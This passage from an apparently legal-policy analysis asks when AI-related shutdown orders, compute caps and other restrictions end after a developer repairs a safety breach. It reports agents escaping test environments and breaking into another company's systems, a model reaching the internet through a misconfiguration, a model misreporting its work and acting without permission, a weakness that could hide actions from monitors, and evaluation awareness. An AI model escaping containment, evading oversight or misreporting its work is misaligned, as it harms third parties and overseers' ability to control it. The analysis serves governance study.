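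According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the AI Office can use the corrective powers in the 2019 product regulation against these systems. It can require a developer to bring a system into compliance, take it off the market, meet conditions before offering it, make it inoperable, or destroy it, which would leave nothing to return. It is less clear what the AI Office could order a developer to destroy, because these powers cover systems, and Article 93, which covers models, does not mention destruction. A developer can delete a chatbot without deleting the weights it runs on.

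The procedure makes it clearer to a developer how to end a measure, and it comes closer to published release criteria than anything in Article 93. Before finding a violation, the AI Office must explain which measures it is considering. Its final decision must, where relevant, order the steps needed for compliance and set a reasonable period for them, and the developer must then describe what it has done. However, the same paragraph does not require the AI Office to confirm that the developer is now in compliance, so it could remain unclear whether the breach has formally ended even after the developer has carried out every step.

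A developer can also offer commitments during proceedings, and the AI Office may make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case only for a material change in the facts, a broken commitment, or false or incomplete information. It can do so on its own initiative or "upon request", but the text does not specify whose request counts. If the developer's own request counts, the developer could use this route to drop a commitment that a later repair had made pointless.

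The developer may have to pay for its own supervision, because the AI Office can reclaim all its costs in cases of non-compliance, including staff and technical resources. The Office can also order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and that provision has no time limit.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

This bill best shows how an American shutdown order might continue after a repair. It applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, and to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

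The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. The others, which have no damage threshold, include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

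Incidents during structured testing do not count. This exclusion could decide the case of the hypothetical developer in the first section, whose model got out of a test environment and damaged other companies' systems. The developer would argue that everything began in a test, and the government would argue that the test ended when the model left the controlled environment. The government's reading seems better, since the damage was real and the other companies had not agreed to take part.

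An order could require the developer to stop running the model, cut off some or all users, or shut the model down. It would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Under the bill, the secretary would also consider requiring developers to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

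The bill has no rule on lifting an order, and no expiry date. Several of its details make that omission worse for a developer that has repaired the fault:

- The trigger is that an incident *has occurred*. A repair cannot change that, whereas it could end non-compliance that an EU authority had to show "persists".
- The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request does not suspend the order. Few developers could find, fix and test a serious fault in that time. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
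- The developer has 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. A repair completed on day 90 would come too late for either procedure.
- The government must carry out an audit, but the audit checks that the developer has obeyed the order. It does not check whether the model is now safe.

The secretary could lift an order voluntarily, and political pressure might make that likely for a popular product. The developer could also ask again informally and perhaps challenge a refusal under general administrative law. But the bill itself gives the developer no right to a new decision based on a successful repair.

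Under the bill, a trivial violation, or a technical defect that leads to one, does not count if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception covers violations of the bill's own duties, such as the duty to have a working shutdown mechanism. Correcting a fault within 30 days would not cancel an order based on a covered incident, because such an incident is a ground for an order whether or not the developer violated anything.

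The developer must also preserve the model's weights and *telemetry* (the records of how it operated) as soon as practicable after an order. Investigators need the faulty version, and a developer might otherwise destroy evidence while making an honest repair. This duty is a restriction rather than a seizure, but it has no end date, so as written it would continue after the model is fixed. Breaking any duty attached to an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days, after notice and a hearing.

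The bill does not specify whether a model repaired by further training is still the same "technology". If it is, the shutdown order covers the repaired model indefinitely, but if it isn't, a developer might escape the order with a little retraining that fixes nothing. An order could avoid both outcomes by naming the faulty version and stating what the developer must show about a successor before releasing it. The bill permits such an order but does not require it.

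### Testing, destruction and chips

Senator Hawley's S. 2938 comes closest to a restriction that ends automatically. It would bar a developer from deploying an advanced AI system unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over whatever the programme needed. The fine for violating the ban would be at least $1 million a day. Once the developer complied, the ban would no longer apply, and no official would have to lift it. The developer and the department could still disagree about whether the developer had handed over everything.

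This works because compliance is easy to define. The developer has to take part in the evaluation, and the bill requires a formal report on the risks found, but deployment does not depend on a good result. A developer could therefore satisfy the condition with a dangerous model. It could also fail the condition after repairing its model, if it refused to share the training data.

The materials may include model weights, which Hawley's bill does not require the department to return or delete after testing. The programme would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill has no instructions for the weights collected by then. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization would be a permanent transfer far larger than any other discussed here, but the bill gives the department no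 power to carry it out.

Sanders and Casar propose a ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development in general. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Because the government must meet that condition, a developer could not shorten the pause even with an excellent safety record, and a slow Congress could prolong it.

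The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of superintelligent systems. Removal implies that a model might survive in a safer form, but the sponsors' summary does not describe how the agency would confirm the removal or whether the developer could then use the model again. Companies that tried to get round the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolution. A dissolved company could not reclaim its chips, but its creditors and shareholders might try to, and the summary does not cover their claims.

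The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would control AI chips whether or not a developer had broken the rules, so fixing a breach would not end the controls. According to the notes on its sixth article, an international agency would monitor the production and sale of AI chips. Sales within member countries would be allowed by default, and sales to other countries would be forbidden. Letting members own chips under supervision would encourage countries to join, according to the notes, which do not cover what happens to the chips of a developer that breaks the rules and then complies.

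According to the notes, the treaty treats AI chips more leniently than the machines that make them because the chips typically have a working life of only a few years. Because of that short life, an order with no end date could cost a chip's owner almost as much as forfeiture.

### Does a missing rule allow an authority to keep assets?

An authority might argue that an order stands until the authority chooses to revoke it. A developer would reply that the legislature granted the power for a purpose and the power lapses once that purpose is met. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer could add that an incident it has fully repaired has lost its "immediacy", so a shutdown that was proportionate in the first week no longer is. The text does not settle the matter, so the answer would depend on general law about proportionality and judicial review.

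Article 93, the Kill Switch Act and S. 2938 don't let an authority take a developer's chips or hold its revenue, so they also don't say when either measure would end. An authority that seized chips would need a basis in general law on search, seizure or forfeiture, which would also govern their return. Instead of holding revenue, the texts rely on fines, which can be imposed after a breach has been fixed. For continuing conduct, the Commission's five-year limit for imposing a fine starts on the day the conduct stops. The texts do cover model weights, as S. 2938 would give the government copies and the Kill Switch Act would freeze the developer's own.

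Congress could fill the gap in the Kill Switch Act by adopting the medical-device rule and requiring the secretary to lift or amend an order once the developer had shown an effective repair. This rule would be harder to apply to AI, because there is no agreed test for whether a model will again pursue goals its developer did not intend, whereas a regulator can test a medical device against published standards. A strict duty to lift or amend orders might lead officials to accept weak evidence or demand proof that no developer could supply. A more modest amendment would keep the government's discretion but let the developer file a new petition whenever it had new evidence of a repair. It would also require the government to explain in writing why the order was still necessary if it refused, and start a new 60-day period for going to court.

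## How can anyone tell that a safety breach is over?

Usually nobody can tell for certain, partly because a breach can be "over" in three senses. The harmful conduct may have stopped, the developer may have reported a repair, or someone may have shown that the hazard is gone. An authority can normally date the end of the conduct. Showing that the hazard is gone is much harder, and may be impossible when the fault lies in how a model behaves.

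A hazard can remain after developers fix the flaw that caused it, as happened with Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers corrected an error in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They released a new version only after OpenAI found that attackers could use the error to run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For months, the computers that used Brotli still had the error.

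A breach formally ends when an authority or court decides that there is enough evidence that it is over. An authority trying to prevent harm will rarely get proof that the hazard is gone, so it has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Courts have a similar problem when a defendant promises not to repeat a violation.

### What a repair changes

The simplest repair is a configuration fix, which corrects a setting in the systems around the model. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. An inspector can check directly that such a setting has been corrected, but the correction closes only one route. The model itself hasn't changed, so it may try another. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws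 and more misconfigured services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A developer can also add a safeguard around the model, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. This doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them could run the model without the safeguard. An authority holding a copy after the repair would still have to guard it as carefully as before.

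Safeguards can stop nearly all attacks and still let some through. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which rivals could use to train their own models. In OpenAI's tests, an average of 54.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards it launched with, compared with 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. Because OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. If the 0.2% rate held, a patient attacker would still succeed about once in 500 attempts.

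A safeguard works only while the developer keeps it running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That is a considerable amount, and a developer might be tempted to cut back the monitoring once the authority had stopped checking.

Retraining changes a model's weights, which can make it less inclined to misbehave in situations that nobody thought to list. It can also break something that worked before. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a system card (a developer's safety report on a model) in which OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 models resisted some jailbreaks less well and that it had to adjust which requests the models refused. So an authority should want a retrained model tested for new faults as well as for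 the fault that caused the breach.

Removing a capability would go further, because a model that cannot write attack code won't write it however cleverly someone asks. However, defenders use the same skill to find weaknesses in their own software, so removing it makes the model less useful. The capability can also return, because training often suppresses an ability without fully erasing it, and later training can bring it back. A developer might restore some of its model's hacking ability by accident while trying to improve ordinary programming. OpenAI warns that a model trained on another model's harmless programming answers may learn skills that also help with hacking.

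### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs its repaired model *n* times and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1% per run. If the public then uses the model a million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 runs aren't enough to show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs.

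How much this matters depends on the failure. A thousand rude answers a day would be a nuisance, but the same number of attempts to break into other companies' computers would be intolerable, even if most failed.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't fully so. A developer might get its 3,000 runs by repeating 100 scenarios 30 times each. If the model tends to pass or fail all 30 repetitions of a scenario, the developer has closer to 100 independent tests than 3,000. The upper limit would then be about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day in the same example.

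OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a clean result of this kind. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July during a test of their hacking skills, so it built a new test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That looks like a real improvement, but the post doesn't state how many tests OpenAI ran, so readers can't calculate an upper limit for Astra's failure rate. If there were no failures in 300 independent tests, the limit would be about 1%.

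In another test in the post, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had just rejected one of its actions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol, but 8.5% still got through this layer of protection. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it would not have satisfied an authority that required the misbehaviour to stop.

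### Why the real failure rate may differ

The 3/*n* limit applies only to situations like the ones tested. A developer usually builds its tests around problems it already knows about, but real users give models tasks that nobody anticipated. In July 2026, while staff were using a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI found failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

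A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI accepts that this limits what its results for GPT-6 Astra show, and the GPT-6.2 system card reports more signs of it in the newer Astra. Developers sometimes read a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaved well, but research by Anthropic and others has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect the real reasons for the model's behaviour (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

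A model can behave worse in real use than it did in tests, but it can also behave better. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports OpenAI research in which models that were more prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. So a model's awareness that it is being tested makes the result less informative, but doesn't always make the model look better than it is. OpenAI's answer, published on 3 December, is to combine fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Those searches can find faults that ordinary tests miss, but they can't show how often the faults occur in practice.

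### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended, and restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In another statement in September, it said it had strengthened its monitoring, alignment and security, including the isolation of its research systems.

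On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a research model got limited internet access through the configuration error. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, after repairing the weaknesses its own agents had found, and announced the restart on 23 October.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said this was not one of the models whose training it had paused. OpenAI found and acted on this separate problem before release, but the problem also shows that one version's good behaviour does not guarantee the next version's.

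OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, but neither company had announced a general halt when Exame published its report on 24 November. At the start of December, OpenAI was releasing new models while acknowledging that its tests could not guarantee how they would behave.

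Anthropic's measures were narrower. Every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but Anthropic said its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By November it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, and had delayed a stage of *pre-training*, the initial training on large amounts of data, to strengthen security. A company can suspend a badly designed test without having found a general fault in its models, so this does not prove that Anthropic's August claim was wrong. Exame does not report when the suspended tests resumed or what Anthropic required before resuming them, so it is hard to judge from this case how good the repair was.

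### How far to trust an early declaration of repair

OpenAI's record is a good reason not to treat a developer's decision to restart as proof that the hazard is gone. The company had strong reasons to fix the problem properly after the Hugging Face incident, and it designed its new network controls so that one compromised component would not open a route to the internet. A model still reached the internet within weeks. If an authority had been holding assets until OpenAI's models could no longer escape, releasing those assets on 28 August because OpenAI was ready to resume would have been too early.

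An authority concerned only with the July attack might reasonably have concluded that the breach was over on 28 August. The attack had stopped, and the September model escaped through a configuration error, not by repeating the attack on Hugging Face. The answer therefore depends on whether "the breach" means that attack or OpenAI's general failure to contain its models. An authority should define the breach in its original order, since afterwards each side will prefer the definition that suits it.

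Part of the August repair worked. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its newer monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is decent evidence that the newer system would catch that attack, but weaker evidence that it would catch a model that is better at hiding. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra can evade monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

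OpenAI had not claimed that every problem was solved, and it disclosed the September incident itself, so the record does not show that it was dishonest. Better monitoring finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed, so a second incident does not prove that the company's safety was getting worse. By 23 October, OpenAI's review of its models' past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Outsiders were still learning how much had gone wrong three months after the Hugging Face attack, which is another reason to be careful about declaring a breach over early.

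The record also does not show that seizing OpenAI's chips would have helped. OpenAI found many of its remaining weaknesses by running AI agents against its own systems, which takes compute. Seizing all of the company's compute might have prevented the September escape, but it might also have stopped OpenAI from finding those weaknesses.

### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended them as one way for AI developers to explain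 why their systems were safe enough to develop or deploy.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed guidelines cover three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **Alignment training.** Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their tests, and set limits on evaluation awareness that could block a run.
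- **Containment.** They would use versions of the model still in training to attack the environments meant to hold it, and repair the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** They would keep records that a model can't alter, and run a live system that alerts a person and automatically pauses a dangerous run.

A safety case could help with the limits of testing by combining several kinds of evidence. Suppose tests show that a model tries to escape in at most 0.1% of runs, and that a monitor catches 99% of attempts. At a million runs a day, there would be up to 1,000 attempts, of which up to 10 would go unnoticed. No practical number of clean test runs could establish a rate that low on its own. But the estimate holds only if the monitor also catches 99% of attempts in real use. If the model tries to escape mainly when it has found a way to hide, the true figure could be much higher. A good safety case would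 state that assumption so that a reviewer could challenge it.

After a breach, the developer would have to explain what caused it, which repair dealt with that cause, and why a similar failure is now unlikely. This explanation would be more useful to an authority than an announcement that the problem is fixed, and would let it set release criteria for particular claims, much as banking and aviation regulators ask for specific evidence before they lift restrictions.

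OpenAI's proposed guidelines have two large gaps for this purpose. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern the release of a model or its use inside the company. They are also the company's own rules, so an authority could not enforce them without a law or an agreement. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company was using safety cases and reviewing safety before each next stage. That is progress on paper, but a developer that writes and approves its own safety case is still the one declaring that the breach is fixed.

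### What outside reviewers can check

Independent reviewers could make such a declaration more credible. The most prominent work of this kind is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. OpenAI could redact their findings, but METR was able to say that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of METR's account.

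A separate review from 21 July to 11 August examined OpenAI's defences in more depth. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. This is strong evidence for outside review, since the researchers found serious faults in a system that OpenAI was relying on to monitor its own models.

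The review is much weaker as evidence that the problems were fixed. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They examined the monitoring system as it was on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

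An authority deciding whether to release assets would need the reviewers to repeat their attacks after the repair and try new ones. It could also ask them to judge the developer's evidence. Redwood Research did this in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, where its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of a mistake in OpenAI's training. This kind of review takes less access than a fresh investigation, but the reviewer depends more on what the developer chooses to provide.

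AI companies and safety organisations still disagree about how much access reviewers should get. The companies worry that reviewers could take secrets to competitors. In December Apollo Research, another safety organisation, complained that OpenAI had limited its evaluation to one part of the training of a single model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). An OpenAI employee replied that this part was the full training history of a frontier model. The article gives little detail, so it is hard to judge who was right. But if the developer controls what reviewers see, an authority can't assume that a review covered the fault that caused the breach. The authority would do better to decide what access reviewers get, and to treat a developer's refusal as a reason to keep the restriction in place.

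## Can a restriction lawfully continue after the violation has stopped?

Under both American and EU law, a restriction can continue after the violation has stopped, but an authority that wants a new restriction after the repair has to show why it is still needed. An existing restriction is harder to remove than a new one is to prevent. In the United States, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once a court has made an order, so a repair can help the developer much more if it is made before the order.

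Courts developed most of the relevant rules in cases about company boards, polluted rivers, schools and jails, so applying them to AI developers requires reasoning by analogy.

### Why stopping doesn't end a case

American federal courts may decide only live disputes. If a court can no longer do anything for the party that sued, the case is *moot* and the judge must dismiss it. A defendant that stops the disputed conduct during the lawsuit will naturally argue that the case is moot.

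The leading decision on that argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953). A man named Hancock sat on the boards of three pairs of companies that the government considered competitors, one of them Sears Roebuck and Bond Stores. The government sued under an antitrust law against such overlaps. Hancock soon resigned from one board in each pair, and the trial judge dismissed the case because he did not see the "slightest threat" of a future violation.

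The Supreme Court held that the case was not moot. To have it dismissed as moot, the defendants had to show that there was "no reasonable expectation" that the violation would be repeated, which the Court called a heavy burden. Hancock's statement that he had resigned and did not intend to return was not enough.

But to get an injunction, the government had the burden of showing a "cognizable danger of recurrent violation", which means more than the bare possibility that was enough for the case to continue. A judge should consider whether the defendant's promise to comply is sincere, how effectively it has stopped the violation and, in some cases, what the past violations were like.

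The government failed, though it pointed out that Hancock had held three overlapping pairs of seats, had kept them through what it called five years of official persuasion, and had never conceded that they were illegal. The Court said this might have persuaded it as the trial court, but the trial judge had a reasonable basis for refusing. The government had also filed no evidence contradicting the defendants' sworn statements. It remained free to sue again over any new violation.

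Justice Douglas dissented. Hancock was a partner in the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which by his own account traditionally asked for a board seat when it financed a company. Douglas wanted the trial judge to examine the bank's practices as well as Hancock's resignations. An authority that distrusts an AI developer's working practices could make a similar argument. The majority's opinion does not rule this out, but the authority would need evidence of those practices.

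Laidlaw, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), ran a wastewater plant in South Carolina that violated its discharge permit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge imposed a civil penalty of $405,800 but refused an injunction because the plant had by then been complying for some time. Laidlaw later closed the plant, dismantled it and put it up for sale, according to the Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of SCRAP*, although it was unclear whether the company still had its permit.

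The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether the closure made the case moot, because the parties disputed the facts. A case becomes moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur. *Standing in Environmental Citizen Suits* (Healy, 2000) discusses this standard. Justice Stevens added that later compliance might make an injunction unnecessary without cancelling a valid money judgment, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Envtl. Servs. (TOC), Inc*. So a developer that shut down the data centre where a breach occurred would have a strong argument against an injunction, but it might still have to defend the case.

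The most recent of the three decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024), is about how much a promise not to repeat the conduct has to cover. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the government had put him on its No Fly List for unconstitutional reasons, including his religion, and that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the list if he informed on people at his mosque. The government removed him in 2016, after he sued, and argued that the case was over. An official declared that Fikre would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information".

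The Court unanimously found this inadequate. The declaration covered what Fikre had already done, but the government might still relist him if he did the same things again. The years that had passed since his removal were not enough either. Justice Gorsuch explained that under a softer rule a defendant could stop when sued, get the case dismissed, start again, and repeat the cycle. The decision was provisional, because the Court assumed that Fikre's uncontested allegations were true.

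A developer's promise can have the same weakness. A promise not to run a particular version of a model in a particular test environment gives little assurance about the next version. But the Court did not require the government to admit wrongdoing, so a developer could deny breaking the law and still prove that its repair would last.

The same rule applies when the government is the defendant. If Anthropic's customer Legion had not dropped its suit over the Fable 5 order, the Commerce Department would probably have struggled to convince a judge that lifting the order had ended the dispute, because the department had reserved the right to reconsider.

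### How long a court order lasts

A party that wants an American court to change or end an order normally applies under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The court can grant relief if the judgment has been satisfied, or if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". The rule also covers a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court turns into an order. The Supreme Court has changed its position on how much the applicant must prove.

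The Supreme Court set a very strict test for changing a decree in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932). The largest American meatpackers had accepted a decree in 1920 whose terms included a ban on entering the grocery trade. Ten years later they asked the court to lift the ban, arguing that the food industry had changed. A lower court partly agreed, but the Supreme Court restored the ban. Justice Cardozo required a clear showing of "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. He thought the packers were still large enough to crush smaller rivals, so the danger that had justified the decree remained.

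If that were still the general test, a developer under a compute cap would be unlikely to get it lifted, because repairing the fault would not make the cap a grievous wrong and the repair would not be unforeseen.

The Court relaxed the test in *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991). In 1972 a federal judge had ordered the city's schools to desegregate, partly by busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods. The school board later returned younger children to neighbourhood schools and wanted the order dissolved. The Court held that desegregation orders were meant to be temporary and that the board did not have to meet the *Swift* standard. The trial court should consider whether the board had complied in good faith since the order was made, and whether it had eliminated the remaining effects of past discrimination as far as practicable. The Court said that a judge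 need not take a past violator's promises at face value, but that its record of compliance is relevant.

*Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) set out a test for modifying consent decrees. Officials in Boston had agreed to build a jail with single cells for people awaiting trial. The number of prisoners grew faster than they expected, and the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The Court held that a party seeking to modify a decree must prove a significant change in facts or law, and that the new terms must be suitably tailored to that change. A party that actually anticipated the change when it signed the decree would ordinarily not get relief. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test.

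That last condition is awkward for an AI developer, because everyone who signs a decree about a faulty model anticipates a repair. The developer would do better to argue that the order has achieved its purpose, and *Horne v. Flores* (2009) is its best authority. A federal judge found in 2000 that Arizona was not adequately funding lessons for pupils who were learning English, and later imposed fines to force the state to act. Arizona changed its funding and its teaching methods, and state officials asked for relief from the orders. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the lower courts had focused too much on whether the state had increased funding in the required way, and should have considered whether it was now complying with federal law by other means. The Court said that continuing to enforce an order is improper once there is a "durable remedy".

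The officials still had to prove that circumstances had changed. A developer relying on *Horne* would therefore have to prove that its repair was durable, which is difficult because clean tests of a model are inconclusive. *Horne* and *Dowell* also relied heavily on the need to return control to elected state and local officials, an argument a private company cannot use. Lower courts have disagreed about how far the flexible approach extends to ordinary commercial decrees.

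Rule 60(b)(5) applies to courts, so it does not help a developer end an agency's own order, such as an export-control letter or a shutdown order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

### Proportionality and past infringements in the EU

In the EU, the Commission usually makes the order itself, and a court reviews it if the company sues. The main limit on a continuing order is proportionality. The Court of Justice gave a standard statement of the test in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to the EU's ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. A measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim and necessary to achieve it, so an authority with several suitable options must choose the least burdensome. The measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

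The Court upheld the hormone ban because it gave lawmakers wide discretion on agricultural policy and would strike down only a manifestly inappropriate measure. The Commission would probably claim similar discretion for technical judgments about AI, but a court would still check whether the Commission's evidence was accurate and supported its conclusion.

A repair most affects whether a restriction is still necessary. Before the repair, a ban on running the model may be the only measure that works, but afterwards monitoring might be enough.

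In EU competition law, Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission order a company to stop an infringement and impose remedies that are proportionate and necessary to end it effectively. If the infringement has already ended, the Commission can still find that the company committed it, but only if the Commission has a "legitimate interest" in doing so.

The Commission has to show that interest. In *GVL* (1983), a German society that collected royalties for performers had stopped refusing to act for foreign artists who lived outside Germany. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision against it, because there was a real danger that the society would resume the practice unless the Commission confirmed that it was illegal. In *Sumitomo* (2005), the EU's lower court annulled findings against two Japanese vitamin producers whose infringements had ended, because the Commission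 had not shown why it needed to make those findings.

This is similar to the American concern with recurrence, but it supports a smaller measure. A finding of past infringement establishes that the company broke the law without restricting what it does next. If the AI Act contained the same rule, the Commission would have a good reason to record the developer's breach after a repair, but a weaker reason to cap its compute, because a remedy can hardly be necessary to end an infringement that is completely over. The Commission could reply that the infringement has not "effectively" ended while its causes remain.

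Interim measures come closer to what an authority would want after a dangerous incident. Under Article 8 of the competition regulation, the Commission can impose them in urgent cases if there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition and it finds an infringement at first sight. They must run for a specified period, which the Commission can renew if necessary and appropriate. Interim measures against a general-purpose AI model need no fixed period, so a developer that wanted a time limit would have to argue that proportionality requires one. It could also argue that its repair had removed the urgency.

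EU courts judge a Commission decision on the facts at the time it was made, so a repair completed a month later is not a reason to annul it. The developer would have to ask the Commission to reconsider and, if it refuses, challenge the refusal.

### A six-month compute cap

If the authority in the hypothetical case gives back the 10,000 chips but for six months lets the developer use only 5,000 of them, the developer loses as much computing as it would if the whole cluster were shut down for three months.

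An authority would first need the legal power to continue a restriction after the violation has stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a survey of forty AI governance instruments, found that none of those in force addresses computing hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a developer to throttle the technology involved in an incident. That might cover the chips running the faulty model, but it is a poor basis for limiting the developer's entire cluster. Without such a law, a US authority would need the developer's consent or an existing statute that lets a court grant an injunction.

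Assuming it had the power, a US authority seeking an injunction after the repair would have to prove a cognizable danger of another breach. The original escape would be part of its evidence, but the authority should also show that something about the developer makes a repeat likely, for example that staff ignored early warnings or that the company still approves tests in the same way. OpenAI's second containment failure, within weeks of restarting, shows that a repeat can happen, but a court would want evidence about the developer in front of it. If the authority wanted the cap before a full trial, it would also have to show that irreparable harm was likely. Perez notes that the Supreme Court has rejected a mere "possibility" of such harm as too lenient a standard.

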